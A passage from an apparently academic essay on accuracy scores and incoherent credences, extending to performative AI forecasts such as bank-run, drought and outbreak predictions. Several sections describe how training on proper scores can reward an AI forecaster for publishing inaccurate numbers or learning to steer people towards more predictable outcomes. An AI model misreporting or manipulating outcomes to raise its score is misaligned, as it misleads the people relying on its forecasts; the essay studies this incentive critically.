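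Campbell-Moore lists four ways for Caie's defenders to respond to such disagreements. They could argue for a single measure, or let the right measure vary with the person and context. They could also treat inaccuracy as vague, and require only that credences do best on at least one acceptable measure. Or they could hold that one measure is correct although nobody knows which, but then people couldn't tell whether they were rational. Treating inaccuracy as vague seems adequate for the milder boss, where nearly the same credences do best on both strictly proper scores, but less so for Campbell-Moore's sentence D, where quite different credences do best on each.

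### Knowing and choosing one's credences

With credences (4/7, 2/7), Alice's expected score is 3/7 whether or not she knows that she has them. But she could follow a recommendation to adopt them only if she knew the boss's rule and could tell when her credence had reached 4/7. Konek and Levinstein's criticism also depends on her knowing her own credence. They hold that she ought to prefer a credence of 5/7 because she can work out that this is her chance. If she couldn't tell what her credence was, she would have less reason either to adopt the incoherent pair or to abandon it.

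Caie's argument that a coherent Annie can't fully know her own credence counts against coherence only if such ignorance is a serious failing. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even a person who is grossly ignorant of her own beliefs need not be exposed to bets she is sure to lose, as long as she follows a generalized version of the usual rule connecting her beliefs with her beliefs about them. The rule doesn't protect Annie from bets on her own sentence, but Roush's argument removes one reason to think that a rational person must know her own beliefs.

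Alice must also be able to move her two credences independently. If her confidence in success and her confidence in failure always add up to 1, she can't have incoherent credences, and her best score in Threshold Promotion is 0.50. If the sum can reach even 1.1, she can have credences of 1/2 and 0.6, which score 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. So whether incoherent credences are the most accurate available depends partly on human psychology.

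### Incoherence from limited reasoning

People are often incoherent because they have too many beliefs to check them all against one another. In *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that people who can't be fully coherent still have reason to come closer, because reducing incoherence in the right way makes credences more accurate in every possible world. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The nearest coherent pair is (0.6, 0.4), and halfway there is (0.7, 0.5). If it rains, her inaccuracy, measured as the sum of squared errors, falls from 0.40 to 0.34 at the halfway point and 0.32 at the coherent pair. If it doesn't rain, it falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and then 0.72.

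How a person becomes less incoherent matters, since she can also do so by moving towards a confident falsehood. The argument also assumes that the facts stay fixed when her beliefs change. If Alice starts from (1/2, 1) in Threshold Promotion and moves halfway towards the nearest coherent pair, the change gets her promoted, and her score worsens from 0.25 to about 1.16.

Boris Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), objects to ranking people by how incoherent they are, because an incoherent person can become more or less coherent depending on what she happens to learn. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that a coin landed heads and 0.5 that it landed tails. Her credences in "heads and rain" and "heads and no rain" are 0.3 each, so they add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Her credences in "tails and rain" and "tails and no rain" are 0.25 each, which add up correctly. If she learns that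 the coin landed heads and divides by 0.5 as usual, she ends up with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If she learns that it landed tails, she has 0.5 in each and is coherent. It seems wrong that her rationality should depend on how the coin landed, but this objection doesn't support incoherence itself.

Uncertainty about logic provides a better case for rational incoherence. Williams (2018), in *Rational Illogicality*, imagines two experts who disagree about the liar sentence L ("L is not true"). Beth keeps classical logic and is certain of "L or not-L". Ada thinks the paradox refutes classical logic and rejects "L or not-L" completely. A listener who finds both views plausible has credence 0.5 in "L or not-L". This breaks the probability axioms as usually stated, which require credence 1 in a classical logical truth. But any more extreme credence seems unwarranted given the balance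 of arguments.

According to Williams, the accuracy argument gives a person reason to avoid credences that are less accurate than some alternative in every world *she* regards as possible. Since the listener takes Ada's view seriously, those worlds include some that classical logic excludes. A coherent rival may be more accurate in every classical world but not in every world the listener regards as possible. Williams therefore replaces the usual requirement with doxastic probabilism, which ties the probability axioms to the possibilities a person recognizes.

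The listener's credence doesn't affect whether L is true, and she isn't trying to gain accuracy by changing anything. Her incoherence, unlike Alice's, would disappear if she settled her doubts about logic. Alice may have no such doubts and still face the same scores.

### Incoherent forecasts from language models

Researchers have found a good deal of incoherence in the probabilities language models give. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten logical checks to models' answers to forecasting questions. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the simplest check 58% of the time. A model failed if it was at least as inconsistent as a forecaster who gives an event probability 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

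A more recent test treats probabilities as betting prices. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, in separate sessions. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit, per unit staked, from betting against the answers. This profit equals the smallest amount by which the forecasts could be allowed to move and still be made coherent. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, some of whose forecasts would have to move by about 20 percentage points.

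Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on problems with a hidden cause, such as whether a news source is careful. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly, and separately estimated the probabilities of the possible causes and of the event given each cause. By the law of total probability, the direct estimate should equal the one calculated by combining the others. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average discrepancy, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and showed that much of the incoherence in some models was not random variation.

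Caie's argument doesn't apply to any of this incoherence, because the outcomes didn't respond to the forecasts. The stock market didn't react to answers given in a private test, and Potash's problems had fixed correct answers. So a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible world would also have been more accurate if the model had given it. The incoherence also lacks the pattern that accuracy would favour in a case like Alice's, where one credence departs from the chance to influence the outcome and the other matches the chance. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when told that the user's phone battery was at 70%. When they asked all 14 questions together, its incoherence almost vanished.

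In these tests, incoherence was also associated with inaccuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between models' incoherence and their Brier scores. Within each of Potash's models, larger discrepancies were associated with larger errors, though partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a survey and proposal for training models with such tests, reports that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts has reduced incoherence on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. If that incoherence had served accuracy, we would not expect training for accuracy to reduce it.

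Coherence alone doesn't make a forecaster good. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and generated related questions for each. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning about the whole group of questions. On 1,587 test questions, the revisions reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%, so most of the gain came from using the reasoning.

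Yuan and colleagues also warn that simple corrections can make forecasts less accurate. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns the total error over all the related propositions, while they score the original questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to an event that happens and 0.3 to its negation. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, (0.8, 0.2), reduces the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08 but raises the error on the original question from 0.01 to 0.04.

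*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that predicts the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities. Even if that is right, it would not make those probabilities accurate. A language model could be in Alice's position only if people acted on its forecasts in ways that changed the outcomes, which raises the separate question of what its training rewards.

### What would decide the matter

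Caie and most of his critics agree about the scores, so further calculation won't settle whether Alice's incoherence is rational. Their disagreement is easier to see with the milder boss. With credence 4/7, Alice knows her chance of promotion is 5/7. She is incoherent because she takes an epistemic bribe in one credence and matches the chance in the other.

The act evaluation supports Alice for the same reason it supports Emily's denial of the child in front of her and Friedrich's certainty of a terrible day. Pettigrew accepts the verdict about Emily. Anyone who rejects it needs to find a relevant difference between the two women's cases before using the act evaluation to defend Alice. Alice's incoherence is a difference, but it hardly makes her credences look more reasonable than Emily's.

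Caie's argument also depends on what a credence is. On Joyce's view, the 4/7 that Alice's boss detects may not be a credence at all, because Alice will rely on 5/7. Caie's argument would then be about the wrong state. If 4/7 is a real credence that Alice doesn't rely on, it is less clear why it should matter to a theory of rational belief.

Defenders of the state evaluation have to explain why fitting the world matters if it isn't a goal to promote, and where the rules of evidence come from. They can't assume that the most accurate beliefs are always the rational ones. Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) discusses a student who thinks some of her beliefs are probably irrational but keeps them because she expects them to be more accurate than the rational alternatives. He argues that it can be rational to hold beliefs one considers irrational, but that the believer's views about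 accuracy can't justify holding them. If he is right, Caie's defenders need a further premise to get from "these credences are the most accurate" to "it is rational to have them".

Threshold Promotion is a harder case for the state evaluation than the milder boss case, because Alice has no honest credence to give up for a bribe. Konek and Levinstein deny that rationality must always be attainable. If it must, the least inaccurate pair of credences is a natural candidate for what rationality requires, and that pair is incoherent.

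## What accuracy scores reward when an AI forecast moves the outcome

Many people already act on AI forecasts. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly probabilities for when the monsoon would reach them. The date matters because crops may fail if a dry spell follows planting. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines two AI weather models with a statistical model of past seasons. Telephone surveys in two of the states found that 31–52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, according to the IANS news report *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. These figures are self-reported, but Aitken and colleagues also cite randomized experiments in which weather forecasts changed what farmers did.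 In *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million to bring such forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years.

Monsoon forecasts don't affect when the monsoon arrives, even if farmers read them, so a strictly proper score works as intended on these forecasts. Their Brier score in 2025 was about 20% better than that of a forecast based only on historical dates. If the same system forecast how much land farmers would sow by the end of June, its forecasts could change how much they sowed.

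The same contrast holds for hurricanes, where a forecast cannot change the storm's track but can change how many people are still in its path. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States from 2005 to 2022. They found that forecasts drive spending on protection, and that damage rises significantly when forecasts understate the storm. Improvements in forecasting since 2007 cut total costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The study did not cover deaths, but a casualty forecast would face the same difficulty wherever people evacuate because of it.

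In this evidence, AI forecasts changed decisions and hurricane forecasts changed the amount of damage. Direct measurements of an AI forecast changing the quantity it predicts are harder to find, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that such effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. For example, a hospital may predict that a patient will develop a condition so that doctors can prevent it. If the treatment works, the prediction looks like a mistake. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting such effects by intervention testing, and cites earlier work showing that naively updating a model on the resulting data can make the model worse.

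### Training by accuracy

Developers now train forecasting systems directly on accuracy scores. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model gives a probability p for an event and receives the reward −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward for its main experiments. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Do Your Own Research*, where they trained a small model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better for these scores).

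Those questions had already been resolved, so the model's answers could not affect the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses live questions for training instead. Each evening the system asks a model about events due by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. It stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes a day later and updates the model. The forecasts could in principle affect the outcomes in the meantime, but there is little chance of that while they stay in storage.

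When people act on a forecast, its expected reward depends on the outcome it helps to produce. The forecast with the highest expected reward is then the one that the act evaluation selects. The same is true for a human forecaster who gets a bonus for accuracy. Unlike Alice, though, a forecaster can publish one number and believe another. If someone publishes 0.625 knowing that the resulting chance is 0.6875, their published forecast is wrong, but their belief need not be irrational.

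### A forecast of water rationing

Suppose a town in a drought publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that it will have to ration water this summer. If the forecast is 0, nobody saves water and rationing is certain. The higher the forecast, the more water people save, and a forecast of 1 lowers the chance of rationing to 1/2. If the forecast is x, the chance is f(x) = 1 − x/2, the same response function as Alice's milder boss has.

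The arithmetic is therefore the same. The expected Brier penalty, 1 − 2.5x + 2x², is lowest when the forecast x is 0.625. The chance of rationing is then 0.6875, so the best-scoring forecast is about 6 percentage points too low. The accurate forecast would have been 2/3.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain why misreporting lowers the expected penalty. They split the penalty into the squared error of the forecast and the variance of the outcome, which is highest when the chance is 1/2. A forecaster normally can't control the variance, but in this town the forecast affects both parts.

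| Published forecast | Chance of rationing | Squared error | Variance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.0039 | 0.2148 | 0.2188 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.2222 | 0.2222 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Lowering the forecast from 2/3 by one percentage point adds about 0.0002 of squared error and removes about 0.0017 of variance. The first small departure from accuracy always adds very little squared error, because squaring a small error makes it much smaller. Lowering the forecast further keeps improving the expected score until the next step would add as much squared error as it removes variance.

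The town would probably choose neither number. A forecast of 0.625 makes rationing about two percentage points more likely than the accurate forecast would, and a forecast of 1 would reduce the chance to 1/2, at the price of being badly wrong. Accuracy scores, accurate forecasts and the public interest therefore point to three different reports. (A system that could publish a separate, incoherent forecast for "no rationing" could lower its total penalty on the two forecasts further, as Alice could.)

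Larger errors can arise when a forecast tends to fulfil itself. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a new app will still be running in a year, and people join apps they expect to last. If the forecast is x, the app's chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.5x. The accurate forecast is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. But the expected penalty for a forecast of x is 0.3 − 0.1x, which is lowest when x is 1. The system therefore scores best by forecasting that the app is certain to survive, although its chance is then only 0.8.

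### Honest forecasts and proper scores

The most detailed study of this problem is *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023). They were interested in "oracles", proposed as a safer form of advanced AI that only answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. A proper score looks like a natural objective for an oracle, as long as its answers don't influence what it predicts.

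In their model, an expert, human or AI, reports probabilities for a list of outcomes and tries to maximize a strictly proper score. The expert knows the response function f, but the person who chooses the score does not. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, because it then equals what the expert believes once the report is public. They give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast x, and the chance of a run is

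f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper could truthfully print any of them. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected penalty of 0.09, though printing 0.1 makes a run on the bank 10% likely and printing 0.9 makes it 90% likely. A report of 1 scores best, with an expected penalty of 0.054, even though it is not a fixed point, since it makes a run 94.6% likely.

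Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. For any such score and any fixed point at which no outcome is certain or impossible, there is a response function that has no other fixed point and under which some other report scores better. This holds even if changing a report must always change the chances by a smaller amount. Their proof starts with a world in which the chances always match the report, so confident reports score better than hesitant ones. If that world is changed slightly, so that the only remaining fixed point is a hesitant report, some confident report still scores better.

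Nor are such cases rare. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the probability that any such fixed point is also the best-scoring report is 0. For two outcomes, we can see why from a condition that holds at the best report x, unless it is 0 or 1:

x − f(x) = f′(x) · D(x)/D′(x)

Here f′(x) is the influence of the forecast, meaning how fast the chance of the event changes with the report. D(x) is how much better the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, and D′(x) is how fast that difference grows as the report rises. Under the Brier score, D(x)/D′(x) is x − 1/2, so the gap in the town with the drought is −0.5 × 0.125 = −0.0625. The gap disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the forecaster scores equally well whether or not the event happens, which under the Brier score occurs at a report of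 1/2.

### A score that almost works

When there are only two outcomes, the condition also suggests a remedy, which is to choose a score that makes D(x)/D′(x) small everywhere. An exponential function grows in proportion to its size, so if D(x) = e^(Kx), the ratio is 1/K at every report. The gap between the best report and the resulting chance is then at most the influence divided by K. Oesterheld and colleagues use a score of this kind to prove that the best report can come as close as desired to the chance it produces, as long as influence has a known limit.

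In the drought example, setting K to 50 would make the best report 0.66 and the chance of rationing 0.67. But an error of a given size would lower the score about 4,000 times as much when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and poorly near 1/2. Paying a person this way would mean offering millions of dollars for accuracy on some forecasts and a few cents on others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has a similar defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

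A score like this also isn't neutral between outcomes, because D(x) is always positive and so the forecaster always scores better if the event occurs. In the bank example, a large K would favour a report close to 0.9, the highest fixed point. Reversing the roles of the two outcomes would favour a report close to 0.1. The score's designer therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, whether the newspaper's AI scores better if there is a bank run.

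With three or more outcomes, even this imperfect remedy is unavailable. One difficulty is that raising the stakes with the probability of the first outcome does not ensure an honest split between the other two. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any limit on influence, no proper score can guarantee that the error stays below a certain positive level. When influence is weak, this level shrinks only in proportion to the influence. The Brier score already keeps the error within a constant times the influence, so the best possible score could improve on its guarantee only by a constant factor.

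Boeken and colleagues later proved a broader impossibility result. When the response to a forecast can take almost any form, no score of the standard kind guarantees that the best report is exactly correct, apart from trivial scores such as one that gives everybody the same reward. This holds even when forecasts are conditional on how people respond. The result is consistent with the exponential score, which works only approximately, for two outcomes and for influence below a known limit.

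### How large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the Brier score with simple response functions, which for two outcomes were straight lines with slopes from 0 to 1. The largest error grows with the slope until the slope reaches 1/2, where the forecast can be wrong by almost 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes the error shrinks, because a strongly self-fulfilling forecast comes close to making itself true, even when it is extreme.

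Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for five outcomes and found the best report for 948 of them. The distance between the reported probabilities and the resulting ones averaged 0.100, and it was above 0.138 for a quarter of the functions. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors over the five outcomes, so 0.100 could mean errors of about 7 percentage points on each of two outcomes. They conclude that errors of more than 5–10% are common in their setting.

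I wouldn't expect errors of this size from most real forecasts. The straight line fitted to the results implies an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that changing the report can change the outcome probabilities by the same amount. A forecast of next week's share prices or of a national election will rarely have that much influence. The simulations also assume that the expert knows the response function exactly and has no motive except the score, so they are better evidence of the incentive than of how often an AI system will act on it. But a small influence can matter if a forecast reaches a hundred million people, because even a modest misreport then affects many decisions.

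### Paying for honesty with audits

One could check the forecaster's honesty separately instead of changing how the score depends on the outcome. Alan Chan does this in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Let p be the chance the event would have had if the forecast had no influence on it. The forecaster knows p, publishes x and receives a score when the outcome is known. An audit may then find that x was not p, in which case the forecaster receives a penalty of c. The further x is from p, the more likely the audit is to discover the difference.

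Chan considers two kinds of influence. In the reversion model, which the earlier election example used, a confident forecast makes the outcome less predictable. In the drift model, the chance moves part of the way from p towards the forecast x and becomes αx + (1 − α)p, where α measures the influence. The app example is drift with α = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

Audits reduce misreporting in both models but don't end it. Unless p is 0, 1/2 or 1, publishing p never maximizes the expected reward under a strictly proper score, however large the penalty. The reason is the one that made shading the drought forecast worthwhile. Near p, a small misreport hardly raises the risk of being caught, while the benefit from influencing the outcome is proportional to the misreport. With the Brier score and drift, if the expected cost of the audit is (qc/2)(x − p)², the best report is

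x = p + α(2p − 1)/(qc + 2 − 4α)

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. For the app, this comes to 0.6 + 0.1/qc. If qc is 1, the forecaster publishes 0.7, and if it is 10, the forecaster publishes 0.61. With drift, forecasters exaggerate in whichever direction p already leans. Reversion has the opposite effect, because confident forecasts make the outcome harder to predict.

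Chan proposes to stop rewarding accuracy and instead give the forecaster a fixed payment whatever happens, minus any penalty from the audit. The forecaster can then do better only by reducing the risk of being caught, which is lowest at x = p. For a human expert, this amounts to a salary with a penalty for dishonesty. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and that the audit requires some knowledge of p. If a developer had a good independent estimate of p, it could train the system on that estimate and would have less need for a scoring rule.

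Taking p as the standard of honesty can also reward inaccurate forecasts. With drift, publishing p leaves the chance at p, so the forecast is accurate, but with reversion, publishing p moves the chance away from p. In the election example, where p was 0.8, publishing it lowers the chance to about 0.69, so the fixed payment would reward a forecast that is about 11 percentage points too high. A pollster who publishes 0.8 truthfully reports what the chance would have been without the forecast, but misinforms readers who want to know what it is now.

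### Optimal models and stable models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, introduced machine learning's terms for the two numbers in the drought example. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss after people responded to its deployment. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that results from deploying the first one. For the town, 0.625 is optimal and 2/3 is stable.

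Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two types of coin. The first type lands heads with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ, and the second with probability 1/2 − μ − εθ. The model predicts 1/2 + θ for the first type and 1/2 − θ for the second. Here θ is the model's confidence, and ε is how much that confidence affects the coins. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the stable model predicts that the first type will land heads 63.3% of the time, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 70%, but the coin lands heads 65% of the time.

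Developers usually deal with a changing world by retraining their model on recent data. Suppose the town's system starts by forecasting 1, and its developers repeatedly replace the forecast with the chance of rationing that the last forecast produced. The forecasts are then 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on, converging on 2/3. The fourth forecast, 0.625, has the best expected score, but retraining replaces it. Rationing happens 68.75% of the time when the forecast is 0.625, so a higher forecast would have fitted those data better. The developers can't tell from the data that a higher forecast would also have changed how often rationing happened.

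To raise a forecast's score through its influence on the outcome, one must compare the scores that different forecasts would receive, given the outcome each would produce. A developer can do this by working out the response function, which describes how the outcome depends on the forecast, or by publishing various forecasts and keeping those that score best. Reinforcement learning could find the same forecasts by trial and error, even if nobody intended it, because it reinforces whatever earned a high reward.

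Whether a system would learn to steer outcomes depends on details of its training. Han and colleagues draw several forecasts for each question and score them all against the same outcome. If a developer published one of these forecasts and then reinforced whichever had scored better than the others, as some popular training methods do, a more predictable outcome would raise all the scores by about the same amount. The training would therefore mostly favour forecasts close to the chance of the outcome after publication. But if a system gave thousands of people personal forecasts, each followed by its own outcome, the forecasts that made people more predictable would earn higher rewards than the rest, and the system could learn to steer people.

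### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For a single forecast scored with the Brier score, retraining converges if any change in the forecast changes the event's chance by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that amount. Without such a limit, retraining may never converge. One of their examples is equivalent to Threshold Promotion. In it, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no forecast is stable, although 1/2 is optimal.

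In the bank example, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.9 if the starting forecast is above 0.6, and to 0.1 if it is below. The developers would end up with an honest forecast either way, but whether the bank was likely to fail would depend on where the forecast happened to start.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss curves steeply enough and influence is weak. This result doesn't guarantee much when influence is strong. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest expected loss. For example, suppose a forecast of x makes the chance of an event 0.1 + 0.8x. Retraining converges to a forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly accurate because it makes the chance 0.5, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected penalty because it makes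 the outcome more predictable. A forecast of 1, for instance, makes the chance 0.9 and has an expected penalty of only 0.1.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* treats this as a reason to look beyond stable models and optimize performance directly. If the forecast is meant to inform people, I think the example supports the opposite conclusion. The forecast of 0.5 is the only one that readers could take at face value, yet it scores worst because the score improves when a forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

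Later work also examines the value of a good fit to the resulting data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* explains that the data a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality. This is less reassuring if other predictors would have induced different data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider developers who see only some of the people affected, such as an app's existing users. In the worst case, those users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the reverse, so the model is accurate only on the data the developers can see. They prove limits on how wrong a model can be in such cases, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers are looking for algorithms whose models do well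 on the data they bring about. Both stable and optimal models fit that goal, so it doesn't settle which kind developers should want.

### Acts and states again

The two notions resemble the two ways of judging Alice's credences. An optimal forecast has the best expected score if published, which is how the act evaluation judges credences. A stable forecast is the best one given the chance it has produced, which is how the state evaluation judges them. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) similarly describes stability as predicting well in hindsight and optimality as counterfactual. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Greaves's cases but don't discuss Konek and Levinstein's distinction, and the comparison is my own. The match is exact for a single forecast under a strictly proper score, where the stable forecasts are the fixed points, which are also the credences that Konek and Levinstein permit.

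The match doesn't hold for models that can't express every forecast. Suppose a model must give everyone the same probability, but half of the people have a chance of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, whatever the model predicts. The stable forecast is 0.5, since that is the single number that fits the data best. But someone who knew a person's group and still had credence 0.5 would fail the state evaluation.

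A deployed model can also change whom it makes predictions about. If a bank's model leads to high interest rates for applicants whose repayment is hard to predict, some of them will stop applying, and the model's average score will improve even though no forecast has become more accurate. Alice's score always concerns the same promotion, so it could improve in a similar way only if she could avoid being scored on the propositions she found difficult.

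The two notions also differ in what a forecaster must know. Konek and Levinstein expect a person to use what she knows about how her credences affect the world, whereas retraining can reach a stable model without anyone knowing that the model affects anything. They also offer the state evaluation as an account of rational belief, while stability is only a relation between a model and its data. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable forecasts of the bank run, but depositors have good reason to care which one the newspaper prints.

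## Rules for AI forecasts and stated beliefs that influence outcomes

A newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run can accurately print 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, because each figure matches the chance of a run that it produces. A health agency whose AI forecasts a severe outbreak may have no accurate figure to publish, as in Threshold Promotion. This happens if the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast reaches 50%, and distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. Boeken and colleagues use a Covid-19 version of this case.

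### Publishing only fixed points

The simplest rule is to publish only forecasts that match the chance they produce, which are called fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues defend this as a standard of honesty, since readers can't conclude anything from a forecast that may be far from the resulting chance. Rewarding accuracy doesn't usually lead a forecaster to a fixed point, but a developer who knows the response function can solve for one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a system that reports fixed points only where there is just one and it is desirable, a condition the bank doesn't meet because it has three.

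The outbreak case has no fixed point, and suspending judgment won't help the agency, because the government must still react to whatever the agency says. The government could create a fixed point by changing its own rule. If it imposed distancing at random, with a probability equal to the forecast, a forecast of x would make the chance of an outbreak 1 − x, so a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. But an outbreak would then happen half the time, whereas under the old rule a forecast of 0.5 prevents it. Few governments would give up that protection to make a forecast accurate. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask an AI system about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

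### Choosing between calm and a run

Accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to print 0.1 rather than 0.9, because both forecasts have the same expected Brier penalty. Both are also calibrated, since if the newspaper printed 0.1 about many such banks, about 10% would suffer runs, and if it printed 0.9, about 90% would. Any score that treats "run" and "no run" alike must rank the two forecasts equally, because swapping the names of the outcomes turns one forecast into the other. The exponential score ranks them differently only because it favours one outcome over the other.

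The 0.6 forecast does score lower on accuracy than the other two, because a run is harder to predict at that level. Depositors have no reason to care about this difference, but it might influence an AI system trained on accuracy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this influence. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model keeps naming simple experiments, it may favour answers that are easy to make true.

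The newspaper therefore needs a criterion based on outcomes, such as printing the fixed point at which depositors can expect to lose least. For a sound bank, that is 0.1. But if the bank is already insolvent, a calm forecast may only keep more people's savings in it until it fails. The choice depends on the state of the bank and on whose losses count, and a banking regulator or deposit insurer already has to make such decisions and answer for them. The forecaster is poorly placed to make this choice because it may have a stake in the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* discusses "performative power", a measure of how far a firm's predictions can steer people, and notes that firms with a lot of it can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firm. For example, a newspaper owner who holds shares in the bank would benefit from a calm forecast.

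Announcing the criterion may change how depositors respond. If they know that the newspaper always prints the calmest accurate figure, they learn less about the bank from a figure of 0.1, since a shaky bank could receive the same one. If their response does change, the forecaster has to work out the fixed points again.

### Whether honesty permits it

A forecaster who publishes a fixed point passes the simplest test of honesty, because they believe the number once it is public. But readers will take "a 10% chance of a run" as a finding about the bank, like the record Anscombe's detective keeps of what a shopper buys. If the newspaper chose 10% from several figures that would each have been accurate once published, and chose it because of what it would bring about, the number is also partly like the shopper's list, which the world is supposed to match.

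Statements of the second kind are often honest. "I'll be there at eight" tends to come true because the speaker has said it, and nobody mistakes it for an impartial estimate. The newspaper's readers would make that mistake if they concluded that it had examined the bank and found it sound. So it seems the newspaper can honestly print 0.1 if it also says that the figure takes into account the effect of publishing it, and that other figures would have been accurate too. If depositors stay calm only when the newspaper leaves this out, then 0.1 is not a fixed point for an honest newspaper.

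### Forecasting the result of each response

A forecaster can avoid predicting how people will react by forecasting what will happen under each action they might take. The agency can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements stay true whatever the government does.

Boeken and colleagues work out when this succeeds. Let F be the published forecast, A what people do after seeing it, and Y the outcome. A conditional forecast gives a probability for Y under each possible A. They call its target forecast-invariant if

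P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that someone sets the forecast to F. In words, once we know what people did, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast influences the outcome only through A and no hidden factor influences both A and Y. There is then exactly one correct conditional forecast, so the forecaster never faces a choice among several or a lack of any.

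They also prove a converse about causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what may influence what. If the diagram contains a route from the forecast to the outcome that bypasses A, one can construct a mechanism that fits the diagram and uses that route to make every forecast wrong. So someone who knows only the diagram can't be sure that a correct forecast exists unless A blocks every route. A particular mechanism may still have correct forecasts when a route is open, as in the bank example.

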